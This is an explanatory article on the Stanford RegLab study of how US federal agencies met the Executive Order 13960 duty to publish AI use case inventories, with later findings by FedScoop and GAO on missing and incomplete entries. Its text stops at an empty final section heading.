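# Incomplete Federal AI Use Case Inventories: The Stanford RegLab Study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho

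## The duty to publish a list of AI uses, and the study that tested it

A December 2020 presidential order requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly list of how they use artificial intelligence. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) found that 47 to 78 percent of these agencies had not published a list by late 2022. The figure varied with which agencies they counted and whether they treated units within a department as separate agencies.

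An agency's AI use case inventory is a list of its AI use cases, or particular applications of AI, such as matching travelers' faces at a border. According to MeriTalk's *Preventing Suicide Fighting Climate Change Agencies Detail AI Use Cases*, the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office, hoped the inventories would help agencies find similar projects elsewhere in government and reuse their methods. The inventories were also meant to build public trust, because the order's drafters expected acceptance of government AI to depend on it.

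### From instructions to publication

The duty comes from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), signed on 3 December 2020. The Federal Register (2020) printed it five days later, so some writers date it 8 December. Section 5 sets a series of deadlines, most of which run from the completion of an earlier step, so a delay in one step pushes back the deadlines that depend on it.

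The process began with the CIO Council, the body of federal chief information officers, which had 60 days, until 1 February 2021, to publish the criteria and format for the inventories. Lawrence and colleagues date its guidance to the fall of 2021, more than half a year late. The council told each agency to enter its use cases in an Excel workbook and upload one file to a shared federal site by 22 March 2022. Agencies had to prepare a new inventory every year, covering both current and planned uses.

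An agency had to share its inventory with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it, and make it public within 120 days. For an agency that finished on 22 March 2022, those deadlines were 21 May and 20 July. The main text of the Stanford paper puts the deadline for posting in March, which seems to confuse the upload with the publication. This matters little, because the authors began searching in late October, three months after the July deadline. MeriTalk reported that the first inventories appeared in June 2022, and *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, by the privacy group EPIC, described partial compliance by some agencies that summer.

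Compiling the list also obliged an agency to check the AI it already had in operation against the order, including nine principles in section 3. Under these, government AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
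- accountable

Some of these are stricter than their labels suggest. The second allows AI only where its benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and the seventh calls for regular testing and a way to switch off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use.

An agency that found a conflict had 120 days after completing its inventory to write a plan for bringing the application into line or retiring it, and to have a designated official approve that plan. The agency was then to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, subject to its existing resources. The order does not require agencies to publish these plans, so a member of the public could read a complete inventory and still not know which entries the agency itself considered defective.

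The duty to publish is fairly weak. It applies "to the extent practicable", and agencies may withhold what privacy, law enforcement or national security requires. The order sets no penalty for an agency that files nothing. Its closing section makes implementation depend on available appropriations and creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen cannot sue under the order to obtain a missing inventory.

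### Exempt agencies and exempt uses

The order does not cover the Department of Defense, agencies or parts of agencies whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community, or independent regulatory agencies. Congress lists the independent regulatory agencies by statute, and they operate at some distance from the White House. Lawrence and colleagues count 19 of them, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The order also applies only to agencies that have AI uses within its scope, and it does not specify whether an agency with none must declare that.

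Agencies that do have to file may leave out certain uses:

- classified or sensitive uses
- AI in defense or national security systems, where the agency may itself determine that a system qualifies
- AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation
- AI research and development

The duty still covers a wide range of AI, including old and new systems, stand-alone tools and AI built into larger systems, and software written by agencies or contractors, as long as the AI serves the agency's mission, improves its decisions or gives the public a specified benefit.

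The exemptions are harder to apply than they look. An agency must list planned uses but may omit research and development, and a prototype could be either. The exemption for common commercial products made sense for autocorrect in a word processor. But Lawrence and colleagues doubt that it suits a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is also a common commercial product but which an agency might rely on for something important.

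For the meaning of "AI" the order borrows, "as a reference point", a definition that Congress had written into the defense act for fiscal 2019. It has five branches. In plain words, AI includes:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when given data;
2. a system that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
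3. a system designed to think or act like a human, neural networks included;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and deciding.

Lawrence and colleagues call this definition "potentially quite broad", which seems right. Machine learning is only one example under its fourth branch, so a program that sorts benefit claims by hand-written rules could arguably count. The CIO Council kept the definition and added worked examples, leaving much of the classifying to the agencies.

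### The duty in statute

The inventory duty gained a firmer legal basis than an executive order, which a later president can revoke, when the Advancing American AI Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the defense act for fiscal 2023. The act appears as a note in the U.S. Code. Under section 7225, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies on management and budgets, must require each agency head to prepare and maintain an inventory of the agency's AI use cases. The requirement applies within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years".

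This duty is similar to the one in the order, but the order binds agencies directly, whereas Congress told OMB to bind them. The act's definitions keep the exception for common commercial products, as AGORA's copy of the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows.

The statutory duty is also temporary. It expires in February 2028, five years after the sixtieth day from enactment (21 February 2023), or in December 2027 if the five years are counted from enactment itself. Unless Congress extends the provision, the duty will then rest on the executive order, which has no expiry date, and on whatever instructions OMB has in force. OMB currently relies on both the act and the order, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites them alongside a 2025 OMB memorandum.

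### The authors and the two versions

The study came out of Stanford's RegLab, a research group on regulation and government. Christie Lawrence, the first author, was then at Stanford Law School and the Harvard Kennedy School. Isaac Cui, the second author, was a student at Stanford Law School, and Daniel Ho was a Stanford professor. Ho had also co-written the ACUS report, a 2020 survey of machine learning in 142 large agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States. The team used the report as a benchmark.

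Cui studied physics, politics and regulation before law. The Knight-Hennessy Scholars profile *Isaac Cui* lists master's degrees in regulation and in applied social data science from the London School of Economics, and gives the law of democracy as Cui's main interest. Cui was evidently also interested in how government staffs itself. Ho's list of *Other Writing* includes a 2023 policy brief on talent exchanges for state governments, which Cui and Ho wrote with Anne Joseph O'Connell. The paper on AI governance includes no breakdown of who did which part of the work, and its findings belong to all three authors.

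They published the findings twice. The white paper, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, appeared on 20 December 2022, three days before the defense act became law, so it can hardly have prompted the new provision. The conference paper followed in August 2023, at a meeting on AI, ethics and society in Montréal. Both describe the situation in late 2022 and give the same headline figures, but the conference paper also records which agencies had filed by July 2023. The white paper calls Executive Order 13960 the "AI in Government" order, while the conference paper calls it the Trustworthy AI Order.

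### Forty-five legal requirements

Lawrence and colleagues examined the inventories as part of a larger study of whether the federal government could carry out AI policies that it had already made binding law. They chose three texts. Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, promotes American research and competitiveness in AI. Executive Order 13960 sets rules for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI, a new occupational category for federal AI staff, and a center of expertise at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

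The authors went through these texts line by line and pulled out every instruction of the type "shall publish" or "shall consider". They then searched public sources, up to 23 November 2022, for evidence that someone had carried it out. A requirement with a deadline counted as implemented even if the work was late, so the CIO Council's tardy instructions score as a success. Where the public record could not settle the matter, the authors marked the requirement unknown. They left out one item, the 180-day period for carrying out remedy plans, because it had not yet ended. The detailed tables in their appendix give these results:

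| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The main text counts 11 requirements as implemented, "or roughly 27 percent", but the appendix's count of 12 is almost certainly right, because 12 out of 45 is 27 percent and 11 out of 45 is 24 percent. The main text's summary table also swaps the headings of its two outer columns, so it labels the 27 percent of requirements that agencies implemented as not implemented. The abstract's "fewer than 40 percent" is true but imprecise, and may come from the paper's figure of 39 percent for the 2019 order alone.

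The authors could not tell whether the government had met 26 of the 45 requirements, which matters more than these slips. In many of those cases, no one had to report anything publicly. The government had met 12 of the other 19. The tally is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot follow how the government implements its AI laws, but weaker evidence that the government ignored them. The seven failures are harder to excuse because each task had a fixed deadline. They include all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act.

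The team also made two agency-by-agency checks. In the smaller one, the team found that only 5 of 41 agencies had published the plans for regulating AI that the 2019 order called for.

In their line-by-line review of Executive Order 13960, Lawrence, Cui and Ho marked as unknown whether agencies had compiled their AI inventories, shared them with one another or drawn up plans for defective systems, since all of that can happen out of public view. For their larger check, of the inventories, they therefore had to look at publication, the one step an outsider could test at each agency, by checking its website.

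## How the team counted the agencies that had not filed

### From 278 agencies to 220

To check the websites, the team first needed a list of federal agencies, which is hard to get because definitions of an agency vary. Lawrence and colleagues started from a 2018 sourcebook that Jennifer Selin and David Lewis compiled for the Administrative Conference of the United States. Its data file lists 278 bodies. Some are parent agencies, meaning departments and other top-level bodies, and the rest are sub-agencies within them, such as the Federal Aviation Administration within the Department of Transportation.

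The team removed the defense, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies that the order exempts. It also made some corrections by hand. For example, it dropped the Northern Great Plains Regional Authority, which no longer exists, and added the Executive Office of the President, though the authors concede that this is probably not an agency. The final list had 220 agencies, 78 of them parent agencies.

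Lawrence, Cui and Ho call these 220 agencies "potentially subject" to the duty. Some of them may have had no AI to list, and the order did not make clear whether such an agency had to file. The number of agencies that had to file is therefore uncertain, and much of the study is designed to deal with that uncertainty.

### Four searches for each agency

The team's results are current to at least 11 November 2022, and it made some spot checks into early December. For each agency, it looked in four places:

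1. the web address on the agency's own site that the CIO Council's guidance had designated for inventories
2. Google, using the agency's name and the words "artificial intelligence use case inventory", then its acronym or common name if the full name found nothing
3. the search box on the agency's website, or on its parent's website if it had none of its own
4. AI.gov, the website of the National AI Initiative, which kept a collection of agency inventories

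Anyone with a browser could do all of this in a few minutes. The authors intended that, reasoning that inventories meant to inform the public should be intuitive and quick to find. The count therefore tests whether an ordinary person could find an agency's list, which is slightly different from whether the agency had made one.

### Six results from one search

The team reported results for all 220 agencies, for the large agencies (those with more than 400 employees), and for the agencies where the ACUS report had already found at least one use of machine learning. For each group, the team counted once with sub-agencies as separate agencies and once with parent agencies only.

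| Agencies without an inventory | Sub-agencies counted separately | Parent agencies only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| AI uses known from the ACUS report | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The result changes by about 30 percentage points depending on which group of agencies is counted, and by less than six depending on how sub-agencies are treated. Small agencies raise the percentage in the top row. Subtracting the parent agencies that the team classed as large from all parent agencies leaves 41, and 40 of those had no inventory. The exception was the National Science Foundation, which stated in its inventory that it had no AI uses to report. Many of the other 40 may have had nothing to report either, so the 78 percent figure is weak evidence that agencies disobeyed the order.

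The appendix also reports a filing rate of 77 percent among CFO Act agencies, well outside the headline range. These are 24 large agencies that a 1990 law requires to have a chief financial officer. The order covered 22 of them, and 17 of those had posted an inventory or declared that they had no relevant uses. Only 17 parent agencies in the whole sample had filed, so these must be the same 17, and none of the other 56 parent agencies had posted anything. From the same search, someone could therefore fairly report a compliance rate of 77 percent for the big departments or under 25 percent for the whole executive branch.

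### How the Justice Department scores 80 percent

Parent agencies published all the inventories except one, which came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a unit of the Department of Commerce. To count the other sub-agencies separately, the team credited a sub-agency with an inventory if its parent's list assigned it at least one AI use.

The Department of Justice, for example, had 14 sub-agencies in the sample. Its inventory listed uses at two of them, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and two more uses in offices outside the sample. Under this rule, the department and the two bureaus count as filers and the other 12 sub-agencies do not, so 12 of these 15 agencies, or 80 percent, have no inventory. In the count of parent agencies, Justice is one agency that filed.

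The 80 percent figure badly overstates the failure if the 12 units told the department that they had no AI, while the parent-level figure misses it completely if they ignored the department's request or never received one. The authors think it very likely that units in some departments did not respond. The team also applied its rule strictly, giving the Federal Highway Administration no credit even though the Department of the Interior's inventory mentions a project the highway agency had funded.

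### The 23 agencies with known AI uses

The 23 large parent agencies with known AI uses are the most informative group, because an agency that uses AI should have something to list. Twelve of them had an inventory:

- the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, the Interior, Justice, Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs
- the Environmental Protection Agency
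- NASA
- the Social Security Administration

The other 11 did not, by the team's count:

- the departments of Education, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and the Treasury
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the General Services Administration
- the Legal Services Corporation
- the National Archives and Records Administration
- the Railroad Retirement Board
- the Small Business Administration
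- the International Trade Commission
- the Postal Service

According to the paper's main text, "only 11" of the 23 agencies had published an inventory. This is a mistake, since 11 is the number that had not. The summary table and the agency-by-agency list both show that 12 had.

HUD is an awkward case because it posted a page stating that it did not "currently have any relevant AI use cases". The team treated any posting as compliance in its counts of all agencies and of large agencies, so HUD is a filer in both. In the count of agencies with known AI, the team marked HUD as a non-filer because the ACUS report had found AI at the department. The team also cited a 2021 news report about an AI platform for detecting fraud in HUD's grant spending. Marking HUD as a non-filer in this count is defensible, but it means the bottom row of the table measures something slightly different from the rows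 above it. If the team had counted HUD as a filer throughout, the parent-level figure would be 10 of 23, or 43 percent.

### Objections to the count

Lawrence, Cui and Ho accept that many agencies may have had no AI, which could explain the 76 percent figure. They therefore looked separately at 49 agencies with known AI uses and found that nearly half had no inventory. This group came from the ACUS researchers, who had searched between January and August 2019 and found 157 uses at 64 of their 142 agencies. The ACUS researchers counted a use only if the agency had deployed machine learning for a core function or considered doing so, and they excluded pure research papers. Removing agencies outside the Stanford sample, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, left the 49 in the table.

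An agency that reports no AI uses may still have some. The Small Business Administration, one of the 11, later posted an inventory dated May 2023 that declared no AI uses. FedScoop, a government technology news site, pointed out that the agency had announced a use of AI that same month, to vet loan applications. An agency spokesperson explained that the first phase of its review had focused on internal efficiency.

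The team may also have missed some lists. The authors reply that inventories should be easy to find, that AI.gov was supposed to hold all of them, and that an inventory the team could not find in four searches would be a failure of implementation anyway. This is a reasonable standard of transparency, but it changes the claim from "the agency did not publish" to "the public could not readily find it". The CIO Council had only "encouraged" agencies to use the designated address, so an agency could post its list elsewhere under an unusual title without breaking a rule. Still, the team seems unlikely to have missed many lists, because EPIC, working independently, also found in August 2022 that a majority of agencies had not met most of the deadlines.

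The ACUS data were three years old by the time of the count, and some of the systems might no longer have been running. The data covered only machine learning, a narrower category than the order's definition of AI. They also included uses that agencies were merely considering, some of which the order might exempt as research. Lawrence, Cui and Ho argue that their estimate is conservative, because agencies had probably adopted more AI since 2019 and some were using kinds of AI that the ACUS researchers had not looked for. The Department of Energy, for example, is missing from the group of 23, although its own inventory lists 45 uses.

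This argument shows that the count of agencies with AI was too low, but not that the share without an inventory was too low, since the agencies left out might have been better at filing. The team's other figures suggest that they were worse. Outside the group of 23 there were 14 large parent agencies, and 11 of them had no inventory.

The team also rechecked the known AI uses at all 23 agencies against the order's definition and looked for signs that they were still current. Where the original example was unclear, they searched for a newer one. Two agencies remained doubtful because public documents mention AI at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission only obliquely, and the International Trade Commission's project may have been exempt research. Dropping both would leave 9 of 21 agencies without an inventory, or 43 percent. Treating HUD as a filer as well would lower this to 8 of 21,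 or 38 percent. "Nearly half" therefore depends on a few judgment calls, but even by the lowest count, more than a third of the agencies with known AI uses had no published inventory.

### Why agencies did not file

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame weak bureaucratic capacity, meaning that agencies lacked the staff, expertise, money and leadership to do what the law required. Compiling an inventory takes some expertise because someone has to find the AI systems across an agency and decide which of them count. That decision can depend on small details. In the CIO Council's worked examples, which EPIC reprinted, an agency may leave out Microsoft Office's AI writing suggestions, but not if the software lets the agency custom-train the AI. People who can make such judgments are scarce in government. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs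 went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry.

The pattern by size fits this explanation, since small agencies hardly filed at all. Later remarks by Drew Myklegard, a federal technology official, fit it too. He said in FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* that agencies were getting better at collecting and sorting the data as the inventories entered their third year, which implies that they had been worse at it at the start.

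But the agencies with the most staff are also the ones the White House watches most closely. The CFO Act gave OMB more authority over financial management at the agencies it covers, and the 22 that were subject to the order all belonged to the CIO Council, which wrote the instructions. Lawrence, Cui and Ho suggest that the council may have struggled to reach agencies that were not members. FedScoop later reported, citing Lawrence, that more large agencies with known AI uses had filed since the white paper, and the Stanford team notes that all but one of the late filers they knew of were CFO Act agencies. In a few months, an agency can more easily answer a White House reminder than build up a technical staff, so supervision seems to explain the late filings at least as well as capacity does.

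Agencies may also have failed to file because they faced no penalty. Lawrence, Cui and Ho cite the economist Avinash Dixit, whose work on public organizations implies that agencies with many tasks and many overseers will neglect duties that nobody enforces. They also cite a 2019 study by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who found that agencies were inconsistent in publishing their guidance documents even where the law required it. But the CFO Act agencies also faced no formal penalties and most of them filed, so if enforcement matters, much of it may come from informal pressure.

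The timing of the order may also have mattered. Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election, and agencies may have doubted that a departing president's policy would last. This explanation looks weaker by late 2022, because the next administration had not revoked the order, and the CIO Council had issued its instructions under that administration. The 2019 order is of limited use as a comparison, because the plans it called for were due in May 2021, also under a new president. Few agencies published those plans, even though Trump had signed the order nearly two years before he left office.

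Some agencies may have seen the inventory as irrelevant to their main work, while others may have had their own reasons to comply. Lawrence, Cui and Ho suggest that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which listed 36 uses, might have been advertising its need for more AI funding. Other agencies may not have known that the order applied to them. The Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress set up to fund legal aid, may not have considered itself a federal agency.

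The team recorded only whether it could find an agency's inventory, so its data cannot show why one was missing. The agency may have had no AI, had only exempt uses, compiled a list but never posted it, or ignored the order. The study also does not measure capacity at individual agencies, for instance by their vacancies or number of technical staff, so it cannot show that agencies with less capacity filed less often.

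Researchers could, in principle, test whether a lack of capacity explains the missing inventories. Lawrence, Cui and Ho cite work by Alexander Bolton, Rachel Potter and Sharece Thrower, who studied 22,000 regulations under White House review and found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's priorities. Without a comparable test for the inventories, the case for capacity rests on general scholarship and the pattern by agency size. In their conclusion, Lawrence, Cui and Ho first write that the findings "strongly suggest" a resource shortage, but then recommend more money for agencies "if our findings are due to bureaucratic capacity". The conditional wording fits the evidence better.

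## What the published inventories left out

Some agencies that published an inventory left out AI systems they had already described in public. Lawrence and colleagues found the omissions by comparing the inventories with privacy assessments, annual reports and the ACUS report. They describe a handful of cases, including important systems, but do not estimate how many systems were missing overall.

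### AI that agencies had disclosed elsewhere

The clearest omission is the Traveler Verification Service, which Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses to match the faces of people entering and leaving the country. DHS wrote in its published privacy assessment of the system, *Traveler Verification Service* (2018), that Congress had required a biometric entry and exit system, and that the border agency had put this one into operation after several years of testing.

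By 2022 the border agency had published six such assessments and 13 preliminary privacy reviews of its biometric operations, and had set up a public website about the technology. It said it aimed to be "aggressively transparent". Yet the DHS inventory left out the system, though it listed other AI uses at the agency.

None of the order's exemptions fits this case well. The system was in daily use, so it was not research, and its existence was public. DHS could have declared it a national security system, since the order lets agencies decide that, but Lawrence and colleagues report no such explanation. DHS seems unlikely to have been hiding a system with its own website. An oversight would also be a little odd, because many entries in the DHS inventory link to privacy assessments, so its compilers knew where to find them.

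DHS had added facial comparison to its inventory by November 2023, five years after the 2018 assessment. EPIC's *FedScoop* (2023), a summary of the news site's report, quotes EPIC lawyer Ben Winters calling the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning."

The Social Security Administration listed only five uses in its inventory and left out its Anti-Fraud Enterprise System, predictive software that picks out high-risk transactions for staff to review. The agency had published a privacy assessment of this system too, and had described it in its annual performance reports. It does not seem to have finished installing the system, which makes the omission easier to defend, but agencies had to list planned uses as well as current ones.

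The Department of Energy listed 45 uses: 34 from Idaho National Laboratory, 10 from the Office of Electricity and one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its fossil energy office, which had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway" in 2020, does not appear in the inventory. Lawrence and colleagues consider it implausible that the 45 uses are a full account. Many of the fossil energy projects may have been exempt research, so the true shortfall could be much smaller than 60, though it would be surprising if all of them were exempt.

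The Internal Revenue Service's Return Review Program, which uses machine learning to detect tax refund fraud, was missing for a different reason. Neither the IRS nor its parent department, the Treasury, had published an inventory, although the IRS had published a privacy assessment of it and oversight bodies had criticized the program in several reports. Someone who looks for the Treasury's inventory and finds none knows that information is missing, but someone reading the DHS inventory in 2022 had no reason to suspect that it lacked the department's best-known facial recognition system.

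### Departments where one unit supplied most of the list

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of the 49 AI uses in the Department of Commerce's inventory. The Patent and Trademark Office and the International Trade Administration listed five each, the telecommunications agency two and the minority business agency one. The department's head office listed none. At the Department of the Interior, the Geological Survey supplied 55 of the 65 uses.

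Scientific agencies probably use more AI than most, since they analyze large amounts of satellite, sensor and image data. But differences in reporting effort could produce the same pattern. At the Department of Energy, each of the three reporting units named a single contact for all of its uses. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that these units had put someone in charge of AI transparency and that the others had not. If so, the length of a department's list depends partly on how many of its units assigned someone that responsibility.

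### Three questions the rules left open

Lawrence and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to rules that don't make clear what it means when an agency publishes nothing, whether a parent agency or its sub-agencies should report, and what counts as AI.

The order did not specify whether an agency with nothing to list had to declare that, so a missing inventory was hard to interpret. The Railroad Retirement Board, for example, posted nothing, even though the ACUS researchers had found AI there. An outsider could not tell from the missing inventory alone whether the board had since dropped the AI, considered it exempt or ignored the order.

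Even a declaration of no relevant uses is hard to interpret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted one. In *Federal Government AI Use Cases*, a 2023 comparison of the published lists, the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute found it "difficult to believe" that NIST used no AI, and suggested that all of its uses might be classified or sensitive. The exemption for research seems a likelier explanation, since NIST is a scientific agency.

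The rules also did not say how departments and their units should divide the work. The Department of Transportation, for example, could have listed the Federal Aviation Administration's uses itself or left the agency to publish its own inventory. When a unit was absent from a department's list, readers could not tell whether the unit had no AI or had never answered the department's request.

In the Interior Department's inventory, some of the Geological Survey's entries describe joint projects with the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. Neither of those two agencies reported any uses of its own. The Stanford team counted both as non-filers under its strict rule for sub-agencies, even though they were involved in AI projects.

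Agencies also had to decide largely for themselves what counted as AI. NOAA listed dozens of scientific applications, while Customs and Border Protection's face-matching system was not listed. An agency that reads the definition broadly and one that reads it narrowly can both believe they have complied, but their totals are not comparable.

### How much detail agencies gave

The entries also vary in how well they let a reader judge a system. Lawrence and colleagues compare three.

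Citizenship and Immigration Services listed a model for reducing the number of fingerprint submissions that the FBI rejects. The agency estimated that the model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have avoided 42,763 extra appointments in 2020. Fingerprints would have to be retaken in 11 percent of encounters. The entry is unusually informative because it gives a drawback as well as the benefits, but a reader would still need to know how often the FBI rejects fingerprints to work out how many retakes would be unnecessary. If it rejected 2 percent of submissions, about nine in every eleven would be.

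The Department of Labor's inventory entry explains how the department built a machine learning system to code answers to its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, and how it decided when to rely on that system. Employees first coded written descriptions of injuries by hand, and the department trained its models on the results. It then gradually let the software do more of the coding while monitoring its work. The software eventually handled all six elements that the survey codes, such as the worker's occupation and the part of the body injured, and it assigned 85 percent of the codes for 2019. The entry gives no accuracy figure or estimate of time saved.

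The FBI's entry for its Threat Intake Processing System is much less detailed. It says the system's algorithms "accurately identify, prioritize, and process actionable tips" from the public. The bureau said it can test the code and monitor or audit performance, but it reported no performance measures, so readers can't verify the claim of accuracy.

The order allows agencies to withhold sensitive law enforcement information, and details of how the system ranks tips might help someone evade it. That seems a weaker reason to withhold an overall error rate. The omission matters because investigators may give less attention to a tip that the software wrongly ranks as unimportant, or get to it too late.

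The nonprofit Responsible AI Institute found the same unevenness across the inventories as a whole when it compiled a database of 337 published uses and classified each by type of AI, purpose, duration and effect on the public. Several inventories omitted the type of AI, so the analyst had to infer it from the description or mark it as unclear. Very few agencies stated how long a system had been running, and none gave costs. The Department of Transportation marked three rows as "redacted".

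Gaps in the lists can also mislead people who analyze them. The Responsible AI Institute concluded that agencies used very little facial recognition except for security on government property. That may have been a fair reading of the published entries, but DHS had not yet listed its border agency's use of face matching on travelers.

### FedScoop's review of the large agencies

FedScoop's August 2023 investigation, *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem*, examined the inventories of the more than 20 CFO Act agencies that the order covers. Reporters compared the inventories with other public documents, much as the Stanford team had done, and also asked the agencies to explain the reporters' findings.

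They found another facial recognition program missing from the DHS inventory, this one run by the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. FedScoop called it perhaps one of the agency's most controversial uses of machine learning. The agency's only entry in the inventory was an algorithm for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports. DHS did not respond to questions.

The Small Business Administration had declared no AI uses despite announcing one for vetting loan applications. HUD still maintained that it had none, but the ACUS report had identified a prototype chatbot there, and HUD had written in December 2020 that its housing loan agency would add AI chatbots. The order covers planned uses, so this evidence matters even though it does not prove that a chatbot was running in 2023.

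The Department of Transportation instead removed an entry after FedScoop asked about it. The department had reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic office used ChatGPT to help write code, but later said that it had included the reference in "error". The reporters found no standard procedure for removing entries, so a reader who hadn't seen the earlier version could easily have missed the change.

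The agencies' replies partly explain why the lists were uneven. The Environmental Protection Agency left out several uses that appeared in one of its own July 2022 presentations, because they were "still in development". Other agencies commonly listed uses under development, according to Lawrence and colleagues, so one agency could list a project that another would leave out.

Agencies also searched for AI in different ways. The Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration and the Department of Education asked their offices to report uses. The Department of Labor relied mostly on its AI center, which already managed most of the department's AI projects, and then contacted other units. The Small Business Administration checked the systems it tracks under a federal information security law. Such a search could easily miss AI that a contractor runs or that staff use within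 a larger program, though FedScoop did not establish whether this happened.

The reporters asked agencies questions and followed the lists over time, so they could learn why an entry was missing and notice when one disappeared. The Stanford team could do neither because it worked from public documents, mostly what was online in late 2022. But the reporters depended on the agencies for explanations, and HUD, the Justice Department and the Interior Department did not reply to questions about how they compiled their lists.

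Late disclosures continued after that review. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that the software company Palantir had appeared in the DHS inventory for the first time, although people had long thought of it as a vendor to the department. One entry was for a generative AI tool that helps immigration enforcement officers extract information from records such as warrants. This is weaker evidence of an omission than the face-matching case, because the tool may have been new and the department could have listed earlier Palantir systems without naming the company.

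### The Government Accountability Office audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had access to records that neither the reporters nor the Stanford team could see. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2023, the auditors obtained both the inventories that agencies had submitted to OMB for fiscal 2022 and the public versions. The audit covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had submitted inventories listing a total of 1,241 uses. The auditors compared each inventory with the CIO Council's instructions, checked electronically for obvious errors, and questioned officials in writing and in meetings.

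Only five of the 20 inventories had comprehensive information for every use listed. They came from the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation, and the departments of Justice and Education. These are all short lists, with 19 uses among them, or less than 2 percent of the total. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO found four kinds of problem:

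- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the responsible office or the system's stage of development, and nine gave stages that were not among the permitted answers.
- Nine agencies included a total of 277 research and development projects, which the order exempts.
- Four agencies had duplicate entries.
- Two agencies, DHS and the State Department, listed things that they later decided were not AI. The State Department removed 15 entries for this reason.

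Some of these faults are minor. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option. The research projects matter more, since they made up 22 percent of all entries. State Department officials said they included theirs because they expected the projects to move into use. The total number of entries could be too high or too low, because some agencies left out systems they should probably have listed and others included projects that did not belong.

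The submissions to OMB also show how incomplete the public's information was. The table compares what the Stanford team found online in late 2022 with what GAO found in the submissions.

| Agency | Uses in public inventory | Uses submitted to OMB | Submitted uses marked for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | 49 | 285 | 266 |
| Energy | 45 | 117 | 0 |
| Interior | 65 | 65 | 43 |
| National Science Foundation | 0 (declared none) | 6 | 0 |
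| Social Security Administration | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Treasury | no inventory | 25 | 17 |

The Treasury had therefore compiled a list by the time of the audit, and the National Science Foundation reported six uses to OMB despite declaring none in public. Energy's submission contained some duplicates, but it was more than twice as long as the department's public list, which supports the Stanford team's suspicion. Commerce's submission included duplicates and research projects, so the department may have had good reason to shorten its list before publishing, but those entries seem unlikely to account for the whole difference of 236. The comparison is imperfect because GAO does not date the submissions, and some agencies may have compiled theirs after the Stanford team's search.

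In the last column, GAO counted a use as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it for release, and treated a blank answer as a refusal, so Energy has a zero even though 45 of its uses were online. GAO reports that agencies "made 888 of these use cases public", but people could probably read far fewer. The nonprofit's database of published uses, from the spring of 2023, had 337 entries, fewer than the 390 that NASA alone had submitted.

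GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and by the summer of 2024 it had not marked any of those recommendations as implemented. DHS offered its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained.

A later FedScoop report, *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*, described the audit as echoing the Stanford research. Both the audit and the Stanford study found the inventories unreliable, but they tested different things. GAO checked the entries agencies had submitted and did not search for missing systems, so it could rate the Social Security Administration's information as comprehensive even though the Stanford team had found the anti-fraud system missing from the agency's public list. The Justice Department also passed, because the required fields covered basic facts such as a contact, a stage of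 development and a summary of up to 200 words, but not how well a system like the FBI's tip sorter performs.

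## What the gaps mean for public oversight, and what has been repaired

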